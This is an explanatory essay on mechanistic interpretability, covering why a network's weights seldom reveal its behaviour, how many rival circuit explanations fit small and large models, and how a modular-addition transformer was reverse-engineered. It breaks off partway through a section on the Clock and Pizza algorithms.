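# Why a neural network's weights do not readily reveal its behaviour, and why size makes the problem harder

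## Weights, behaviour and the gap between them

A neural network is a mathematical function whose exact form depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The weights then stay fixed. Together with the network's layout (which number multiplies what, and in which order), they determine the output for every possible input. The weights and layout therefore describe the network completely, yet people can seldom tell from them what it will do without running it. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs, exists because of this gap.

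Many researchers expect the gap to widen as networks grow. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, attributes the difficulty "in no small part" to scale, and compares a 1989 digit recogniser with 9,760 parameters to recent language models with more than 400 billion. Size can make the problem harder in several ways that are easily confused. There may be too many inputs to test, too many weights to read, too many subnetworks to search (n removable parts give 2ⁿ of them), or too many explanations that fit equally well. These quantities grow at different rates, and the number of possible inputs does not depend on the number of weights.

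### A network of two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, A and B, and one output, y. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. (That last step goes by the name ReLU. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the same recipe for the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.) Suppose training has arrived at these weights:

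- A has weight 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- B has weight 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so B = ReLU(x₂)
- the output has weight 1 for each neuron, so y = A + B

When the inputs are 5 and 3, A takes the value 2, B takes the value 3, and the output is 5. This computation, from the inputs through the hidden neurons to the output, is called a forward pass, and the values 2 and 3 are called activations. When the inputs are 3 and 5, the same weights produce different activations, 0 for A and 5 for B, and the output is again 5.

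A few more trials suggest that the network outputs the larger of its two inputs, and the weights show why. If x₁ is larger, A equals x₁ − x₂, and adding this to x₂ gives x₁. If x₂ is larger, A is zero and x₂ passes through B unchanged. Even with only six weights, this took some work to see, because the list 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1 does not look like a maximum.

Reading the weights also reveals an error that the trials missed. B outputs 0 when x₂ is negative, so for the inputs −1 and −2 the network outputs 1, although the larger number is −1. Testing on positive numbers could not have exposed this error. "Behaviour" can therefore mean either what a network outputs on a stated set of inputs or what it outputs on every possible input, and a claim about one need not hold for the other.

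Three more terms recur in work on larger networks:

- A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons. Neuron A represents "how far x₁ exceeds x₂" all by itself.
- A *circuit* is a part of the network, neurons and the connections between them, that carries out one task.
- A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

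The way of reading weights that worked above fails for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### A remark in a dispute about linguistics

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) write that even for someone who has all the parameter values, working out what a model does from them is "not straightforward", and that a larger model makes this harder. They report no experiment, propose no measure of difficulty and compare no small model with a large one. They later add that the "truly massive size" of language models, along with computing demands and commercial secrecy, hampers the study of individual neurons, but they do not test this either. The phrase "not straightforward" also leaves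 open whether the task is merely laborious or hopeless.

Kodner and colleagues used the opacity of weights as one premise among several in a reply to Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2023 paper, Piantadosi had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, partly on the ground that a trained model is itself a theory of language. Kodner and colleagues replied that a theory has to explain, and that a model whose workings nobody understands only predicts. They compared such models to Ptolemy's system, whose epicycles fitted the planetary observations of the day better than Copernicus's system did when it appeared. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, was still examining the dispute and partly sided with Piantadosi.

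On the premise itself Piantadosi gives way almost entirely. The published version of his paper, Piantadosi (2024), *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, has a neat illustration of how a theory can sit inside numbers that nobody can interpret. A physicist is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and so writes down one equation that covers both:

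$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

Measurements then pick the value of α. A value near 1 favours the first law and a value near 0 the second, so fitting the parameter amounts to choosing between theories. But the physicist could also have written

$$F(r,\alpha)=\frac{\alpha\,(r-1)+1}{\log\left((e^{r})^{r}\right)}$$

This is the same function, because the denominator equals r². It fits the data equally well, and the best α is the same, but a reader now has to do some algebra to learn what α means. On his account, a trained language model is like this second formula, but with billions of weights instead of one.

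Piantadosi grants that "we don't deeply understand how the representations these models create work", and in a postscript to his critics he agrees that nobody yet knows how the models produce grammatical sentences. But he rejects the conclusion that the models are therefore "not a theory". Some systems, such as share prices, may never have a description simple enough for people to grasp, and he sees no reason to exclude them from science. The two camps therefore disagree about whether people must be able to understand a theory, but hardly at all about whether anyone can read the weights.

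For reasons why reading is hard, researchers who had tried it are better witnesses. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, wrote after long work on InceptionV1, and they name three barriers:

- contextualisation: a weight means nothing until one knows what the neurons at its two ends stand for
- indirect interactions: neurons influence each other through the layers between them, so that no single weight records the effect
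- dimensionality and scale: there are too many neurons and connections to look at them all, so somebody has to choose

Only the last of these is about size itself. The other two already appear in the two-neuron network. The weight −1 cannot be interpreted without knowing that it connects x₂ to A. When x₁ is the larger input, a small increase in x₂ lowers A and raises B by the same amount, so the output does not change, which cannot be seen from any single weight. Both difficulties are presumably worse in larger networks, which have more neurons to identify and more layers for an effect to travel through, but Voss and colleagues did not measure this.

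### A complete description that nobody understands

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the same observation but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Researchers can inspect every weight, elementary operation and activation in a trained image classifier, yet Lillicrap and Kording know of no one who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding a network requires a description that is compact as well as complete.

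They explain this with games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books on it, but any small number of rules leaves out much that would help a player improve. Recognising objects is like Go because it requires so much arbitrary knowledge. No principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them. A network that performs well has learned a great many such facts, and any description of them will be long. They cite work on compressing networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With one possible exception, which they flag, these networks could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand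 than the originals.

If this is right, the difficulty comes from the breadth of the task, and the number of weights is more a result of that breadth than a cause of the difficulty. An enormous network that only played tic-tac-toe might still reduce to three rules, while a small one that stored thousands of unrelated facts would not reduce to anything simpler.

Lillicrap and Kording propose studying learning instead. The code that defines an image classifier and how it learns takes fewer than a hundred lines, and students understand it. The architecture, objective and learning rule are short enough to communicate, and knowing them helps an engineer build a different or better network. Lillicrap and Kording address this advice mainly to neuroscientists, who they think should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

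This is reasonable advice about where to spend effort, but it changes the question. Someone who knows a network's training recipe still does not know what the network will output on a given input, and two runs of the same recipe, started from different random numbers, end in different weights. The authors also do not call the original question closed. They think that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that if this is impossible, researchers might look for a proof.

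### Reading weights as a program

Chris Olah, a co-author of both articles on InceptionV1, gave the more hopeful argument in an informal essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022). The essay starts from the size of the input space, whose volume grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. People usually ask how a network can learn a function over such a space without exponentially many examples, but Olah asks how a person studying the network can understand that function without exponentially much time.

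GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, gives a sense of the scale. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257, and it has room for 1,024 of them. The number of different full-length inputs is

$$50{,}257^{1024}=10^{\,1024\times\log_{10}50{,}257}\approx 10^{\,1024\times 4.7012}\approx 10^{4814}$$

A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

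A model with a thousand times as many weights, but the same vocabulary and the same 1,024 positions, would have exactly the same possible inputs. Doubling the number of positions, however, would square the number of possible inputs. Exhaustive testing was therefore already infeasible for quite small language models, and growth in parameters did not make it more so.

Software has the same problem, and people cope with it by reading the code. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, which is too many to try, but its code may be a single instruction. Olah calls code a non-exponential description of a program's behaviour because it covers every input without getting exponentially longer as the inputs multiply. A compiled binary is also such a description, even though someone who has only its raw machine instructions, without comments or variable names, has to reverse-engineer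 it.

A network's weights are also a finite description that covers every input. For GPT-2 Small they come to 124 million numbers, against 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs. So the weights could do for a network what code does for a program, "if we can somehow understand them". Voss and colleagues had already compared weights to compiled instructions, and Olah extends the comparison term by term:

| Computer program | Neural network |
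|---|---|
| compiled binary | weights |
| processor or virtual machine | architecture |
| program state, memory | activations |
| variable, memory location | neuron or feature direction |

Restricting the analysis to realistic inputs does not solve the problem, even though almost all of those 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs are gibberish and a user cares only about what the model does with realistic text. Olah, who was once quite invested in this idea, argues that realistic inputs fill a much smaller region but still vary in a very large number of ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any photograph from any side, and the result would be another realistic photograph. Similarly, if only ten tokens made sense at each of the 1,024 positions in a text, there would still be 10¹⁰²⁴ sensible texts. Olah mentions two other ways round the problem, studying toy networks with few input dimensions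 or studying a network's behaviour close to one chosen input. Each makes the problem tractable but gives up most of what one wanted to know.

This makes it impossible to check every realistic input, but sampling is still useful. A few thousand texts drawn at random will give a decent estimate of how often a model errs on texts of that sort, whatever the dimension of the space. However, a sample cannot rule out rare behaviour, or behaviour on kinds of input that the sampler never thought to draw, such as the negative numbers in the two-neuron network. The case for reading weights is strongest for those inputs.

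A weight is meaningless without the activations it connects, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Someone interpreting a network must therefore start by dividing its activations into features, as a reverse engineer starts by dividing a program's memory into variables. The reverse engineer is helped by the fact that processors work on bytes, so programs tend to keep each variable in one place. Olah thinks that functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, similarly make a network more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron, but polysemantic neurons show that this often fails to happen. He also admits that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. The definition he likes best, whatever independent units the activations can be decomposed into, does not explain how to find those units.

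He is relaxed about size. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a big, complicated program, and warns against expecting a short explanation. His real disagreement with Lillicrap and Kording is about how long an explanation can be. They require an understanding to be compact, while he requires only that the description not be exponentially long, so it could still fill a library. Someone could therefore accept all their evidence about compression and still think his project is possible, although the description it produced would be very long.

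*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, directly tests the hope of reading behaviour from weights on a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. It replaces the model's neurons with more interpretable features and writes out the direct effect of each unit on each other unit as an explicit connection. This produces about 331 million connections, many of them junk that results from squeezing many features through few dimensions. For instance, the largest connection from the token "IN" to the model's next-token predictions favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

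The researchers could remove the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect on the output while raising the model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. The full description therefore contains a smaller one that works almost as well, but the researchers could not tell from the weights alone which connections belonged to it. The size of a connection was a poor guide to whether it helped, and ranking the connections by effect took measurements over some 537 million tokens of text. The connections that helped also still seemed to outnumber the original model's parameters, so even the smaller description is much longer than a short program. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the number.

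### Many weight settings, one function

Weights are also like code in that the same function can be written in many ways. In the two-neuron network, listing B before A changes the six weights to 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 but leaves the function the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such changes, which they call parameter space symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is reordering. The neurons of a hidden layer can be put in any order without changing the function, provided that each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

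GPT-2 Small contains twelve blocks, each with a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons. The number of ways to order one such layer is

$$3072! = 3072\times 3071\times\cdots\times 1\approx 10^{9381}$$

and since the twelve layers can be shuffled independently, the exponents add up to give about 10¹¹²⁵⁷⁶ orderings for the whole model. Every one of them is a different list of weights with the same behaviour on every possible input, apart from rounding errors.

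Reordering is not the only freedom. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of such factorials as a lower bound for networks with several hidden layers, and catalogues what else can change without consequence. With ReLU one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which does not allow this. Its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, make up for it. Each head compares positions by means of two matrices, and only their product affects the result:

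$$W_Q^{\top}W_K=\left(W_Q^{\top}G^{-1}\right)\left(G\,W_K\right)$$

for any invertible matrix G, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. A second pair of matrices in each head has the same freedom. In GPT-2 Small, G is a 64 × 64 matrix, so each pair leaves 4,096 numbers to free choice, and the 144 heads together leave about 1.2 million, or 1 per cent of the model's weights. Here the number of equivalent settings is infinite.

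The number of orderings, 10⁹³⁸¹, exceeds the number of inputs by more than 4,500 orders of magnitude, but it is a much smaller obstacle to understanding a network. Any one ordering will do, just as it makes no difference to a reader of code which register holds which variable. The orderings do make networks hard to compare. Neuron 17 in one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's reveals little about how much their behaviour differs. Any method that takes raw weights as its data must also treat an astronomical number of different files as the same network.

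Two networks can also give the same outputs over a range of inputs when their weights differ by more than the order of the hidden neurons. Suppose the two-neuron network is rewired so that A = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and B = ReLU(x₁). It still outputs the larger of any two non-negative numbers, but it starts from x₁ and adds any excess of x₂, where the original started from x₂. Reordering the hidden neurons cannot turn one network into the other, and tests on non-negative numbers cannot distinguish them. But when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, the original outputs 1 and the rewired version outputs 0.

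## An XOR network small enough to list every explanation

The two networks at the end of the last section had different weights and almost the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation that a single network with fixed weights works in one particular way that a patient reader could find. They used networks so small that a computer can try every circuit in them and list what each could mean.

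Their example network learned XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and so 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections. Each connection can be kept or deleted, which gives at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. An explanation, in their sense, has two parts: the logic gates that the network combines to get XOR, and the neurons that compute those gates. For example, a network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

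### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

One strategy starts by locating the circuit. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as its own network. They measured each one's circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. A circuit with zero error counts as perfect.

The next step is to interpret the circuit. A gate has only the values 0 and 1, but an activation can be any number, so the interpreter must choose a cut-off for each neuron and label everything above it 1 and everything below it 0. The labels must form a *consistent mapping*, which means that running the network up to a neuron and labelling its activation must give the same value as labelling the activations of the neurons that feed it and applying the gate to those labels.

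The choice of cut-off lets in rival readings. In one network of this size, which the authors document neuron by neuron, a circuit contains a first-layer neuron (call it P) whose activation falls as more inputs are 1:

| Inputs | Activation of P | Label with cut-off −0.003 | Label with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

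P computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. A second neuron, Q, follows the same pattern at different heights. One can therefore read P as "not both" and Q as "neither", or the other way round. On either reading, a neuron in the next layer computes "if not both, then neither", which is true only for 0, 0 and 1, 1. The output neuron negates this to give XOR.

Both readings are consistent on every input, yet they contradict each other about what P computes. Unlike reordering neurons, switching between these readings changes no weights. The circuit has 24 consistent interpretations, and the network's 59 perfect circuits have 114,230 in total.

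The explanations conflict partly because the search considered only gates with two values. With three values, one might describe both P and Q as counting the 1s among the inputs, which would remove this particular conflict.

### Starting from an algorithm

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. It belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if the two respond alike to interventions. The usual kind is an *interchange intervention*, in which the experimenter runs one input (the source) and records an intermediate value, then runs another input (the base) and replaces the same value with the recorded one.

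Take the algorithm "at least one, and not both", with 0, 1 as the source and 1, 1 as the base:

1. On the source, "not both" is 1.
2. On the base, "at least one" is 1 and "not both" is 0, so the output is 0.
3. On the base with "not both" overwritten by 1, the output becomes 1.

If some neuron really holds "not both", then copying its activation from the run on 0, 1 into the run on 1, 1 should also change the network's output from 0 to 1. XOR has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs of a base b and a source s. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which algorithm and network agree after the swap:

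$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{algorithm}(b,s)=\text{network}(b,s)\right]$$

A mapping is perfect if this equals 1 for every intermediate value. This test is harder to pass than a consistency check because some swaps create combinations of values that no ordinary input can. For example, if the base input is 0, 0 and "not both" is taken from the input 1, 1, then "at least one" and "not both" are both false.

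In the network with 114,230 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR. Only four passed, with 12 placements between them. These counts include each algorithm twice. For example, "at least one, and not both" is logically the same as "not (both or neither)", and the two formulas occupy the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. Counting such pairs once leaves two algorithms and six placements, and one of the algorithms is the other with an unnecessary check added. The remaining ambiguity is where "at least one" sits, since it can be in either of two neurons in its layer, while "not both" is always in the third.

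### How the number of explanations grows

The network that the paper presents first has 85 perfect circuits with 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. Working from the other end, the authors tried only two hand-picked algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, some for each algorithm. ("Minimal" leaves out any mapping that another perfect mapping extends.)

They then trained many networks on single gates while varying the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five:

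| Neurons per hidden layer | Connections | Median interpretations, circuit first | Median mappings, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Networks with four times as many connections thus had about 24,000 times as many interpretations and 460 times as many mappings. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. The medians also exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

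Kodner and colleagues offered no measure of how size makes weights harder to read, and this experiment provides one. It keeps the kind of task fixed and changes only the network's size, and it shows that one obstacle, ambiguity, grows much faster than the network. It does not measure the work needed to find an explanation. In a wider network, it may well be easier to find an explanation but harder to say why it should be preferred to the others.

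Learning more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers kept the width at three and trained networks on between one and six gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, after which the trend was no longer significant. They had expected a decrease because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Large language models are wider than small networks but also learn far more, so the two effects work in opposite directions, and we cannot tell from experiments with up to six gates which is stronger.

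Better training did not remove the ambiguity. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of mappings for each. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It takes in 784 pixels and has about 117,000 connections, far too many for an exhaustive search, so they searched only the last few layers, which are three neurons wide. They found 3,209 valid circuits in these layers. Each one forms a valid circuit for the whole classifier when combined with the untouched earlier layers, so the classifier has at least 3,209 too. This shows that a network trained on images can have many circuits, but it is weaker evidence about scale because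 the searched layers have only 21 connections and are about as small as the XOR network.

### Whether it matters

The authors do not conclude that mechanistic interpretability has failed. They take seriously the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and that several explanations may do this equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

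The two readings of P and Q show how far this reply holds. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either reading. Someone who wants the network to treat 1, 1 as "not both" would raise P on one reading and Q on the other, and the two edits may not both work. A practical goal can therefore be enough to rule out explanations, provided someone runs the experiment.

Choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to settle on a single one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They would rather require anyone proposing an explanation to justify what it leaves out as well as what it includes.

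*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the pragmatic view by treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions. It distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. In *underspecification*, many explanations fit the observations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the remedy is to test the network further with better-targeted interventions. The XOR network seems to have both problems. Ordinary runs cannot settle how to label P and Q, and "at least one" passes the intervention test in two different neurons.

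### The same ambiguity in language models

Méloux and colleagues concede that their toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale should show why. Later work has mostly found that the problem persists. Exhaustive search is infeasible in large language models. Even counting only connections between whole attention heads and layers, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections and therefore about 10⁹⁷⁸¹ subsets of them.

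Researchers can find rival explanations without listing them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do a standard task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, share only 96, and both ranked the correct name above the other name in every example. They also found a circuit of only three connections, and when they removed any one of these, the search still found good circuits. But ranking the two names correctly is a much looser test than matching an algorithm under interventions, and some of the rivals might fail a stricter one.

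Circuits with different connections can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. If this is typical, much of the apparent variety comes from which redundant connections the search happened to keep.

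Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found no such agreement. He ran circuit searches on GPT-2 Small, using the "John and Mary" task and 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. When he summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers were responsible and how concentrated the circuit was, the statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement pointed to early layers and the second most common to late ones. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more often than chance.

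The two findings are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept their search method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. More than half of his circuits also came from one lenient measure, which only 13 of 3,960 candidates failed, so some may be poor explanations rather than rivals to good ones. Still, 59.4 per cent of pairs disagreed when the measure was held constant, and 27 per cent disagreed when size was dropped from the statements and only circuits of equal size were compared.

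*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to the XOR experiment in a real language model. Yavuz made exhaustive search possible by starting from just 12 neurons. In one example, a model correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King*. Yavuz overwrote the 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question about the film's main character, and the model answered "Simba" instead. He tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 on questions of this kind in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and overwriting either one was enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between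 unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models share an explanation without choosing what that explanation is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect the task, then check whether internal representations differ more between the models than among variants of the same model. On the "John and Mary" task, Pythia models of very different sizes matched one another well but matched GPT-2 poorly. If such matches are reliable, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The method requires knowing which parts are irrelevant, though, and for this task Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

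### Looser and stricter tests

So far, each intermediate value has corresponded to particular neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually let it correspond to a direction in activation space, and they train a mathematical map to find that direction. The map converts the activations into new coordinates, the experimenter replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, and the inverse map converts the result back into activations. Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

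Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer
- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output
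- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps

The second assumption is important because, if the activations still identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose activations that produce that answer. The map, rather than the network, is then carrying out the algorithm. In experiments, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on the "John and Mary" task in Pythia models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task.

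The theorem revives an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the new version and keep the loose definition, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They argue that a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If she is really comparing two relations, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

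Some of the contorted maps fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tried it on another set, its accuracy was low. Prediction is therefore a useful extra criterion for language models, which always have more inputs to try, but it helps little with XOR, which has only four. Some of the ambiguity in the toy networks may exist because there is so little to predict, but nobody has shown that testing on new inputs would leave only one explanation of a large model.

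Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. For example, a neuron added to a language model could register whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but have no outgoing connections, so that it cannot influence anything. A map that ties this neuron to the direction for singular and plural verbs will still make the subject's gender appear to control the verb. They trained such a map on an ordinary Pythia model, without adding a neuron, and it produced the same effect.

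They found a less artificial case in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. An obvious hypothesis is that it keeps track of whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so if the hypothesis is right, copying the carry information from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers had not found a carry that behaved this way using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear map. They then deleted the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map used, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that Llama adds without the "carry" that had passed the intervention test, but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

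## A transformer that adds numbers, reverse-engineered from its weights

The search for a carry in Llama did not establish how that model adds, but researchers have worked out in detail how a far smaller network does a simpler kind of addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and Llama, to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

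The network has a single layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 hidden neurons, and roughly 226,000 weights. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. It was trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network mainly to explain it.

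### Addition as rotation

The network turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and looks for the answer whose angle matches. For 100 + 50 it goes like this:

1. At what the researchers call frequency 14, the number *a* sits 14*a*/113 of the way round a circle, ignoring whole turns. This puts 100 at 44/113 of a turn (140.2°) and 50 at 22/113 (70.1°). The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50.
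2. The attention heads and neurons combine these four values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They do so through the standard trigonometric identities, for example
$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y\approx(-0.768)(0.341)-(0.640)(0.940)\approx-0.864$$
The sine comes to −0.504 in a similar way. Together they give an angle of 66/113 of a turn.
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match. Since 14 × 37 = 518 = 4 × 113 + 66, the number 37 also sits at 66/113 of a turn and scores 1.
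4. One frequency is not enough, because 45 sits at 65/113 of a turn and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same at four other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. With equal weights for the five, 37 gets 5 points and 45 only about 1.4.

The whole account fits into one formula, in which the α are the weights that the network gives to its five frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

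### What came from the weights and what did not

Nanda and colleagues could read the first and last steps of the algorithm from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the matrix that turns numbers into activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present, and the rest of the network used five of those. At the output, the map from neurons to logits contains 57,856 numbers, but ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies) reproduce it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size.

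The researchers had to run the network to check the middle of the computation. Along each of the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent. The five-wave formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of inputs and candidate answers.

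Ablation then showed that the network depends on these parts. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. Removing the ten directions from the activations made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

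This is about as strong as evidence for an explanation gets. But the network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a laptop can run it on all of them in seconds, and nobody needed the algorithm to find out what the network does. Having so few inputs also made the explanation easier to confirm, because the researchers could check each approximation on every input.

Knowing the algorithm let them follow how the network learned it. They tracked how well the network did with the five frequencies alone, and how badly it did without them. These measurements showed something that accuracy figures alone did not: the rotation method took shape between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers.

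### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can learn a different method. Their networks added modulo 59, and they named the rotation method the Clock. When they fixed the attention in one version of the transformer, so that the heads could no longer adjust it to the input, the network also learned to add perfectly, but by a method they call the Pizza.

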